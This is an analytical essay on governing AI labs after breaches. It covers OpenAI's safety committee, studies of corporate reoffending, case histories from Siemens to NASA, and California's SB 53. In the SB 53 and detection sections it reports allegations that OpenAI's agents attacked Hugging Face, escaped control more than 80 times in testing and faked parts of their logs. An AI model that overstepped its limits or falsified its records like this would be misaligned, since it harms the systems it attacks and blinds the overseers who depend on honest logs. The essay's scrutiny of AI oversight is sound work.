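They have no such power over the safety committee. The nonprofit board can probably replace the committee's members, because a board can usually change the membership of its own committees. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the October 2026 *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from campaigners. A majority that wanted a more compliant committee might therefore be able to appoint one without changing its written powers.

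The attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap. Delaware's terms gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kolter was one such director. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano as a director. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded a research centre on aligning AI with human interests. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

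California's slightly different wording required a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit board, which read literally means someone who was already a director in 2025. Christiano was new, but his appointment still serves the requirement's apparent purpose, perhaps better than moving an existing director would have. He is also not an obvious ally of management. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

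The committee's members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The agreement on what support the company must provide is secret, so such staff may exist. But two or three experts can't examine every training run, and without their own staff they have to rely on what managers show them.

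Incentives are a further problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the value of the nonprofit's interest at the end of 2025, which includes a right to extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The money is for charitable work and doesn't go to the directors, but the coalition Not For Private Gain worries that it could bias them towards speed. By the coalition's count, six of the ten directors on the board before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Under the California terms, the company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

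The rule that directors must ignore profits when making safety decisions does little to solve this, because outsiders can't observe a director's reasons. They could, however, check a published record of which releases the committee questioned, what it asked for and what the company did.

### Whether the leaders must go

Some critics hold that a company won't change until its leaders leave. The argument is strongest when those leaders misled their overseers, because boards and committees act on information that managers mostly control. Keeping such leaders may also teach staff that deceiving the board is safe. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said it is appropriate for a nonprofit's board to dismiss its chief executive if it finds they aren't advancing the mission. Schizer was answering on the assumption that Musk could prove his allegations.

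The opposing argument is that successors face the same investors, rivals and pay, so will make similar choices with less experience. Dao and colleagues' results fit this view. A good successor can also be hard to find. In *Lead you?*, Acharya and Gomulya (2019) found that a company with tainted accounts was less likely to recruit a high-status chief executive if the outgoing one had high status. A lab that dismissed a famous founder might have the same trouble, and could lose many of the engineers who understand its safeguards. A former OpenAI safety researcher testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep the company from falling apart, even though Musk's side was using her evidence to criticise OpenAI's record.

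Neither argument holds for every breach. Siemens replaced most of its top managers after a bribery scandal as part of much wider reforms, whereas Boeing dismissed its chief executive after two fatal crashes and had another serious safety failure about four years later. Arlen and Kahan's question about who gained is a better guide than a general rule. If records show that a leader profited from the breach or hid it from the board, outsiders should give little credit to any reform that leaves the leader in control of the information. If the leader did neither, changing what managers gain from a release and who can stop one is probably more useful than replacing the leader. A lab that replaces a dishonest leader also needs to make these changes, because the successor will face the same temptations.

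At OpenAI, the allegations about Altman's honesty remain unresolved, so the safety committee should not have to depend on his candour. Its chair receives the safety information that goes to the company's board, but this helps little if managers don't keep the board informed. Toner says they didn't before ChatGPT, and that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee now reviews models before their release, so it would probably know of a launch in advance, but it could still miss a warning from internal testing. That would be less likely, under Altman or any successor, if the committee had its own staff with direct access to test records and the right to question engineers.

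## Recoveries and relapses in other industries

OpenAI's safety committee has existed for little more than two years, which is too short to show whether a reform lasts. Other industries have decades of records, including those of a company that gave up bribery, a company that had another safety failure before its settlement ended, and a space agency that flew safely for about 14 years and then lost a second crew.

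### How often punished companies reoffend

The American government doesn't measure corporate crime the way it measures burglary, so researchers rely on prosecutions. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) traced 272 public companies that federal prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018, including those that settled. Fifty-one of them, or 18.7%, faced more than one prosecution in that time.

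This figure understates the chance that a punished company will reoffend, because the researchers could follow some companies for much less time than others. A company first prosecuted in 2002 had 16 years in which prosecutors might catch it again, while one first prosecuted in 2017 had about one.

Fines averaged $256 million for repeat offenders and $122 million for one-time offenders, but the repeat offenders were much bigger companies. Their fines averaged 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for one-time offenders, though a few ruinous fines on small companies could account for much of that gap. Lund and Sarin suspect that the largest companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. The British bank HSBC made a deal with prosecutors in 2012, paying $1.9 billion for helping drug cartels launder money. It made a second deal over currency fraud the year after the first expired,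 and a third in 2019 over tax evasion.

Repeat offenders were as likely as one-time offenders to have had a monitor or compulsory audits after their first offence. That fits the finding that violations return to their old level once a monitor leaves.

Some critics blame the settlements themselves. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for tougher treatment of corporate crime, counted 38 companies that faced a new criminal case after signing a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. Twelve of them faced the new case before the earlier agreement had expired, according to the group's report, *Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019). Prosecutors had signed 535 such agreements since 1992 but had punished a breach only seven times, and in four of those cases they just extended the agreement.

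Claypool concludes that these agreements do not prevent companies from reoffending. The count can't establish that, because it doesn't compare companies that had agreements with companies punished in other ways. The 38 companies that reoffended held 78 of the agreements. If each of the other 457 went to a different company, about 8% of the companies reoffended. That is much lower than Lund and Sarin's figure, but the two rates describe quite different groups, since 81 of the agreements were with Swiss banks under a single tax programme.

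Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compares companies that pleaded guilty with companies that signed agreements. Those that signed agreements became less likely to face another prosecution or an accounting case from the securities regulator, and Shirley found no similar fall among those that pleaded guilty. But the companies with agreements were more likely than the others to break federal, state and local regulations afterwards.

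Shirley thinks the fall in prosecutions plausibly came from the reforms that agreements usually require. Prosecutors may instead be reluctant to charge a company whose reform they have supervised. That would also explain why the improvement doesn't extend to regulatory violations, which other agencies record. Prosecutors choose which companies get an agreement, so companies with and without one may have differed from the start.

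### Why the rates are hard to read

Large companies have more chances to offend. Suppose each division of a company has a 2% chance every year of committing an offence that leads to prosecution. A company with one division has an 18% chance of at least one prosecution in ten years, and a company with ten divisions has an 87% chance. The larger company looks far worse, even though each of its divisions is no more likely to offend. This may partly explain why 36 of Public Citizen's 38 repeat offenders had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

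Detection varies too. Lund and Sarin point out that prosecutors get more attention for pursuing famous companies, so a small company may escape a second case because nobody looked. Prosecutors' priorities also change, so fewer prosecutions need not mean fewer crimes. Corporate prosecutions fell by 29% between 2004 and 2014, but whistleblower tips and most kinds of complaint about financial companies increased in the 2010s. People may have become more willing to complain, especially since whistleblowers can earn up to 30% of what the government recovers.

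An outsider can avoid some of these problems by comparing a company with its own past and counting one kind of violation that the same agency has looked for in the same way throughout. The outsider still can't tell from that count which remedy worked, but following particular organisations over time helps.

### Six cases

| Case | Breach | Main remedies | Who enforced them | What happened next | After how long |
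|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Bribed officials in many countries; settled in 2008 | New leaders, compliance staff, a monitor | American and German authorities | No bribery case of similar size; a bidding fraud at a subsidiary | 11 years |
| Wells Fargo | Opened accounts without customers' permission; exposed in 2016 | End of sales targets, new leaders, a cap on growth | The Federal Reserve | Regulators found other abuses under the cap, then lifted it | 7 years under the cap |
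| Boeing | Misled a regulator about the 737 MAX; settled in 2021 | Fine, compensation, compliance programme | Prosecutors, relying on Boeing's own reports | A panel blew off a plane, and prosecutors declared a breach | 3 years |
| NASA | Launched Challenger in 1986 against engineers' advice | Redesigned boosters, a new safety office | Mostly NASA itself | Loss of Columbia | 17 years |
| US nuclear operators | Failed to pass on a warning before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident | Shared lessons, training, inspections by peers | An industry body, backed by insurers and a regulator | No second meltdown; hidden corrosion at one plant | 23 years |
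| US chemical makers | Poor safety, exposed by the Bhopal disaster of 1984 | Responsible Care, a shared code of conduct | Their trade association, at first without outside checks | More pollution than comparable plants, but fewer accidents | Studies run to 2001 and 2010 |

### Siemens

In December 2008 the German engineering company Siemens settled charges that it had bribed officials around the world for years. It paid American and German authorities about $1.6 billion in all. By then it had replaced its chairman and chief executive, offered an amnesty to employees who came forward, and hired several hundred compliance staff. It also tied part of its senior managers' bonuses to compliance. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, monitored the company for four years.

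Siemens sells trains, turbines and medical scanners to governments, and a bribery conviction could have shut it out of public contracts on top of the fine. Prosecutors let the parent company plead guilty to accounting offences instead, so it still had that business to lose if it offended again.

No bribery case of similar size has come to light at Siemens since, even after Waigel left. But in 2024 Siemens Energy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud. In 2019, when it still belonged to Siemens, its staff had used rivals' confidential information to bid for a power project in Virginia. Lund and Sarin assign each offence to whoever owns the business when the case settles, so the fraud would not count against Siemens, which had spun the business off in 2020.

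Siemens seems to have stopped bribing officials, which is what it was punished for. Its reforms were about that kind of bribery, and they didn't stop some employees from cheating competitors.

### Wells Fargo

Between 2011 and 2015, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as two million accounts that customers had not authorised. Senior managers had set sales targets that staff struggled to meet honestly. Lund and Sarin recount that the bank dismissed 5,300 junior employees, and that the chief executive resigned only after his Senate testimony went badly. The bank dropped the sales targets in 2016.

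In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The order had no end date. Before the cap could be lifted, the bank had to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, and then have an outside party review the changes. Unlike with a fixed fine, the bank lost more business the longer it took to reform.

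The Federal Reserve lifted its cap on Wells Fargo's assets in June 2025. The cap had not prevented all misconduct while it was in place. In December 2022 the consumer finance regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, and some of those practices had continued until that year. Regulators were examining the bank unusually closely, so they probably found problems they would have missed elsewhere. Even so, customers kept losing money for years after the bank had accepted that it had to change.

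Eighteen months without the cap is too short to tell whether the reforms will last. The outside review and the open-ended penalty are still more useful to outsiders than a promise to improve by a set date, because the bank could not get rid of the cap by waiting.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about changes to the plane's flight-control software. Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The agreement required it to improve its controls against fraud, but prosecutors did not appoint a monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress.

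On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Boeing factory workers had failed to refit the bolts that should have held it in place. That May, the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to put an adequate compliance programme in place, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit's ruling on a challenge by crash victims' families to the dismissal of the case.

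Boeing's earlier breach was lying to a regulator, so on the narrowest definition the panel's missing bolts did not repeat it. A passenger would define the problem more broadly, as Boeing's failure to control risks it had a duty to control, and on that definition it recurred within three years.

Boeing's penalty for the breach was fairly modest. Fortune (2025) reports that a deal in which the company would have pleaded guilty fell through because the judge, Reed O'Connor, did not approve it. The Justice Department's public case page, *United States v. Boeing Company*, dates its replacement, a non-prosecution agreement, to 29 May 2025. Under this agreement, Boeing accepted $1.1 billion in costs and further reforms. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he thought he had no authority to refuse, although he said that the deal "fails to secure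 the necessary accountability". The Justice Department defended the deal by arguing that a jury might have spared Boeing any further punishment.

The appeals court turned the families down on 31 March 2026. They then asked all the court's judges to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Boeing and the government opposed the request (Chiem, 2026, *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*).

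The FAA has tested Boeing's reforms more directly. It took away Boeing's authority to certify new 737 MAX planes as airworthy in 2019, and new 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's took turns certifying planes, and the FAA compared their findings. According to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026), the agency restored Boeing's full authority in July 2026 because the results were similar. This is much better evidence than a report that Boeing wrote about itself, but Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, so it doesn't show how they will behave when nobody is checking their work.

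Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before it can deliver planes from a new 737 production line, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in November in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*. The US transport department's inspector general is also examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German news report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

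### NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers gave way after NASA objected. NASA redesigned the boosters, set up a new safety office at its headquarters and launched no shuttles for more than two and a half years.

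The shuttles then flew 87 missions without losing anyone. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch, and another seven people died. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had wanted pictures of the wing, but managers did not try to get them. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

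The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster. The Challenger inquiry had called for an independent safety organisation, but much of the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for its budget. The programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade and was under pressure to meet a tight schedule.

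NASA's repair to the boosters lasted, but an outsider who had checked only that repair would have misjudged the agency. The run of safe flights was also less reassuring than it looked. If each flight had carried a 1% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 42% chance of 87 safe flights in a row.

### Nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had seen the danger, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

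By the end of the year America's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the utilities submitted to this because they believed one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry. Each company therefore had a strong interest in the others' safety. Chief executives also learned one another's grades at a yearly meeting.

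INPO could not close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could, and the industry's insurer took account of INPO's grades. In 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it pressed the utility's board for deeper changes, and the top executives left.

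No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of poor operation, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't be given all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period and every utility joined INPO, which leaves no non-members to compare.

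In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's lid, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed for years. The plant's operator later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over its staff's false statements to the NRC. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. This may encourage engineers to be frank with each other, but it leaves the public dependent on the NRC to find out which plants are badly run.

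### Chemical makers

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared that the public would blame the whole industry. In 1988 their trade association began requiring members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution. For more than a decade the association did not require independent audits of whether members followed the codes, and in the early years it did not expel anyone for ignoring them.

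Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and found that members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) compared similar plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. But when they looked at accidents up to 2010, they estimated that membership had cut them by more than two-thirds.

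These findings could all be correct. An explosion damages the company's own plant and every other member's reputation, so companies had reason to prevent accidents even if nobody enforced the codes. Much toxic pollution is legal and saves money, so companies could sign the codes and still pollute nearly as much. The accident study also covers several years after the association began to require certification by outside auditors, while the pollution studies end before that requirement began. Companies with more to hide may have been more eager to join, and statistical methods can only partly correct for that.

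Anyone who reports an improvement should therefore specify what improved. Responsible Care probably made members' plants less likely to explode, which mattered greatly to the people living nearby, but those people may still have breathed dirtier air than people living near non-members' plants.

### How attention to safety fades

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) uses NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents to develop a more general theory of relapse. In this theory, a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from goals such as efficiency and innovation. The effect weakens with time, the other goals regain their place, and another error follows.

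UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study of 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. An error could be the withdrawal of an unsafe drug, a regulator's refusal to approve a new one, or a new safety warning on a label. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. This extra caution then declined. Polidoro, one of the researchers, said that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and on its other goals.

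Patents and articles are indirect measures. A company that has just lost a profitable drug may apply for fewer patents because it has less money, not because it has become more careful. The researchers built the theory from NASA's history, so that history can't also serve as evidence for it, and the real test is the drug companies.

Staff turnover, reorganisation, pressure from investors and a long period without serious errors can all make an organisation forget what it learned from a failure. Replacing its leaders, which may seem the natural remedy, carries the same risk. A new chief executive has no loyalty to the old ways, but also has not lived through the disaster that discredited them.

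If the theory is right, the first clean years after a breach are weaker evidence of reform. In the earlier example, where each lab's breach rate never changed, three clean years raised the chance of reform from 30% to 80%. Suppose instead that the shock of a breach makes an unreformed lab behave as well as a reformed one for two years before it returns to its old breach rate. The first two clean years then provide no evidence of reform, and three clean years raise the chance only to about 48%. An outsider should give more weight to the third and fourth years than to the first, and still more to a year in which the lab was under commercial pressure.

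Not all studies find that organisations learn from failure, even temporarily. *Driven to Distraction* describes the evidence as inconclusive and even conflicting, and argues that failures caused by human error use up an organisation's limited attention. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* finds that the delay before an organisation responds to one error affects how well it learns in later cycles. This result is theoretical, but it gives outsiders another reason to note how quickly a company began its reforms.

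### A recovery at Severn Trent

The case study *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, 2014) compares how two sets of leaders at the British water company Severn Trent dealt with similar breaches. From 2000 to 2005, Severn Trent's main business gave false data to Ofwat, the regulator that sets water prices. Ofwat lacked the resources to audit every company's figures.

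When an employee reported this in 2004, the board denied it. Senior managers repeatedly reworked the auditors' report on the allegations, and the board sent Ofwat only an edited summary. One of the managers the employee had accused led a disciplinary hearing against him. The employee took his evidence to a newspaper.

A new board took over in February 2005. A year later it learned of more false data, this time about customer service. Investigators found written instructions for staff to swap their real manuals for official ones if outside assessors came to inspect. The company gave the instructions to Ofwat at once. It also refunded customers, accepted fines of about £38 million without appealing, and tied directors' performance to 20 published measures.

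The results looked good. The company missed its pipe-leak targets every year from 2003 to 2007 and then met them. It ranked in the top quarter of the industry on three of nine measures before the reforms took hold and on eight by 2010. In 2009 a panel of judges named it Utility of the Year.

In 2010, only a year after the award, inspectors found fabricated results at a laboratory company in the Severn Trent group. The reforms had not reached this separate business. The group cooperated quickly and two senior people lost their jobs, so its leaders again responded far better than their predecessors had in 2004. But a customer who cared whether Severn Trent's data was honest would count this as a recurrence.

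Gillespie and colleagues interviewed five senior managers and a union official, and the company gave the researchers access to internal documents. Their account is unusually detailed as a result, but people who had led or lived through the recovery had reason to describe it favourably. Several of the measures of recovery also came from the company's own reporting, and the original offence was false reporting. The strongest evidence of change is that the new board gave Ofwat the incriminating manual, even though doing so invited a larger fine.

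### What the lasting recoveries share

Siemens and the nuclear operators have the best claims to a lasting recovery, at least from the failure that started their reforms. In both cases, people from outside the company spent years examining what staff actually did. Someone had the power to impose a loss that managers could not treat as a routine expense, such as exclusion from public contracts or closure of a plant. The reforms also affected managers personally, through their bonuses at Siemens and their standing among peers in the nuclear industry.

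These features were weaker in the relapses. Boeing reported to prosecutors on its own compliance, NASA's safety staff relied on the programme they were meant to question, and the chemical industry's early codes had no outside auditor. But the pattern has exceptions. The FAA could ground Boeing's planes throughout, and had grounded them for 20 months after the crashes, yet the company delivered a plane with missing bolts. Wells Fargo faced an outside reviewer and a very costly penalty, but regulators kept finding abuses for years.

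A more basic reason for caution is that these six cases are famous because of how they turned out, and anyone looking back can search for whatever the successes had in common. If a researcher considers 20 features unrelated to recovery, each with a 50% chance of being present in any given case, there is a 27% chance that at least one will match all six outcomes. If the researcher allows one exception, as the pattern above requires, the chance rises to about 90%.

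Recovery may also be the usual outcome. More than 80% of the companies in Lund and Sarin's sample did not face a second prosecution in the period studied, whatever remedies they had adopted. Siemens did more than most of them, but some companies that did very little have equally clean records.

A better test would choose companies at the time of the breach, record their remedies before the outcomes are known, and follow all of them for the same number of years. The Gujarat trial came closest to this, and the study of corporate monitors approximated it with old records. Both support outside checking, so that feature is more credible than the other two. To test those two, researchers would need the regular count of corporate crime that Lund and Sarin have urged the government to begin.

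## How far other industries' experience applies to AI labs

An outsider might argue that lessons from other industries apply to AI labs. When companies elsewhere broke rules, their conduct tended to improve where outsiders checked it and could punish repeat violations, and a long clean record was some evidence that the improvement had lasted. AI labs are also companies, with managers who answer to boards and investors. By this reasoning, outsiders should want the same checks and penalties at a lab, and should treat a long clean record there as some evidence of lasting improvement.

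The argument has five premises, some of which fit AI labs badly. Breaches must come to light, and someone must be able to punish a repeat. The activity must stay similar for long enough for a company's record to be informative. Rivals must not gain much when one company holds back. Finally, people must be able to survive a repeat, or they can't safely wait to see whether one happens.

### Whether breaches come to light

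An airline can't hide a crash, and a bank's customers may eventually notice accounts they never opened, but much of what can go wrong at an AI lab happens on the company's own computers before it releases a model. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but the figure of more than 80 apparently came from OpenAI.

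Companies in other industries have also hidden breaches for years. Siemens paid bribes for a long time before prosecutors caught it, and inspectors missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But a bank supervisor or nuclear inspector can demand to see the books or the reactor, while most people who examine an AI lab do so on terms the lab has agreed to.

Detailed system logs give labs one advantage. An investigator who obtains the logs can reconstruct an incident more fully than most bank examiners could a conversation between a manager and a clerk. But logs are only useful if accurate, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs.

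### What California's SB 53 reveals

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Californian law places these main duties on large developers:

| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Review it yearly and publish any material change within 30 days | Everyone |
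| Publish a report on each new frontier model | By the time of release | Everyone |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same office, in confidence |

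The first duty matters most after a governance breach, because it turns a lab's own safety policy into a legal obligation. A lab that violates its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). But the lab writes the framework and can change it, so SB 53 would not penalize a lab that weakened a commitment before acting against it.

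The duty to report incidents is narrow. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Most kinds of reportable incident involve physical injury or harm on that scale. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025), a model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if this happens "outside of testing" and significantly increases catastrophic risk.

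The Hugging Face attack began in a test and injured nobody. At a hearing in August 2026, a state emergency official said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the official's office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, but as a result the law did not require a report on the best-known loss of control so far.

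An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that weakened the bill. They limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made labs' assessments of internal models confidential. Outsiders will not see individual incident reports either. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that officials may share individual reports with other parts of government.

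### Whether anyone can punish a repeat

A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is about 0.0006% of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI, which was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. By contrast, the cap on Wells Fargo's growth cost the bank more the longer it failed to reform, and the FAA could ground Boeing's planes. A lab could incur several SB 53 penalties at once, and the publicity might do more harm than the money. Still, the fine alone would not deter a lab that stood to gain a large contract from an early release.

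By early December 2026, no SB 53 penalty against a lab had become public. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Its first complaint, in February, was about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for models that posed a high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, but the Midas Project found no sign of the safeguards.

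Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said The Midas Project had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. The company had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. That is a fair standard, because a lab that interprets its own rule once the rule becomes inconvenient has a strong reason to choose the weaker reading.

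The second complaint is simpler to check because anyone can see whether a document has been published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models. If the framework did promise assessments for those models, the attorney general would not need a company insider to prove the violation.

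California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta is asking for an injunction as well as penalties. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would constrain the company much more than a $1 million fine. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that the company suppressed internal warnings about ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2026). So states can act against a lab without a special AI law, but such cases may take years, and the lab could release many models in the meantime.

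The rules may soon be stricter. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bar anyone not on it from carrying out the audits the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

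### Whether a record stays relevant

AI models change far faster than airliners or space shuttles. Boeing has built versions of the 737 since the 1960s, and the shuttles that flew 87 safe missions between Challenger and Columbia stayed much the same throughout. In the seven months between the Midas Project's two complaints, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.3-Codex to the Astra models. Three years without a serious incident from a lab's chatbots would therefore show little about agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in other companies' computers.

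A governance breach is a failure by people, and the decisions people face at a lab change more slowly than its models do. Managers still have to decide whether to finish a test before a launch date and whether to tell the public when something goes wrong. A lab's record of publishing documents on time or answering its evaluators' questions should therefore stay informative for longer than its record of model failures. This record of conduct becomes less informative, as a bank's would, when the people or the pressures on them change.

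Frequent releases also give outsiders more to observe. A lab that releases a model every two months has six chances a year to publish its safety report on time, while an aircraft maker may launch a new design once a decade.

### Whether rivals gain from restraint

Most American nuclear utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs lost money but not customers. Boeing has a strong rival in Airbus, but airlines wait years for new planes and can't easily switch. An AI lab's business customers can often move their work within weeks. A lab that slows down to fix its problems therefore stands to lose more business, and it may face stronger pressure to speed up again.

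The labs' recent behaviour fits this view. Reviewers for a July 2026 safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Competition may not be the only reason, since even some of Anthropic's critics thought its old policy was unworkable. Still, outsiders should doubt that any one of these labs will keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals are loosening theirs.

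A rule that binds every lab largely removes this problem. A shared fear of disaster, which led nuclear utilities to inspect one another, might do the same. AI labs have a similar interest in one another's safety, since a catastrophe at one could bring severe restrictions on the rest. But the chemical industry's record suggests that this motive does little to prevent harms the public rarely notices.

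### Whether people could survive a repeat

Engineers studied the wreckage of the space shuttle Columbia and the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and both industries continued. Most breaches at AI labs are also survivable. If a lab publishes a safety report late for a second time, nobody dies, and outsiders can lower their opinion of the lab.

The worst AI failures could be unlike those in other industries. SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is within the range of an ordinary air disaster, but some researchers at the labs fear a permanent loss of human control over AI, which would leave no later cases to learn from. Waiting for a clean record is the wrong way to judge such risks, because a lab that took a 5% risk of catastrophe each year would still have an 86% chance of going three years without one.

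The nuclear industry faced a milder form of this problem and tracked minor events, such as unplanned shutdowns, instead of waiting for meltdowns. Outsiders could similarly track how often a lab loses control of an agent during testing. This count is an imperfect guide, because a lab that tests more aggressively will have more of these events, and nobody has shown how well they predict a disaster. Restrictions that work even on an unreformed lab matter more for AI labs than in most industries, because outsiders who misjudge a lab's character may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

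The evidence from other industries supports outside checks on AI labs, and penalties large enough to matter. It gives less support for treating years without trouble as a reason to trust a lab.

### Scores for keeping promises

Outsiders can also judge labs by their own record of keeping promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023 and 2024. They split these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reported its safety evaluations. Two researchers answered each question separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

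The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives their average score on this as both 17% and 23%, apparently because it counts Palantir as a zero in one place and as full marks in another.

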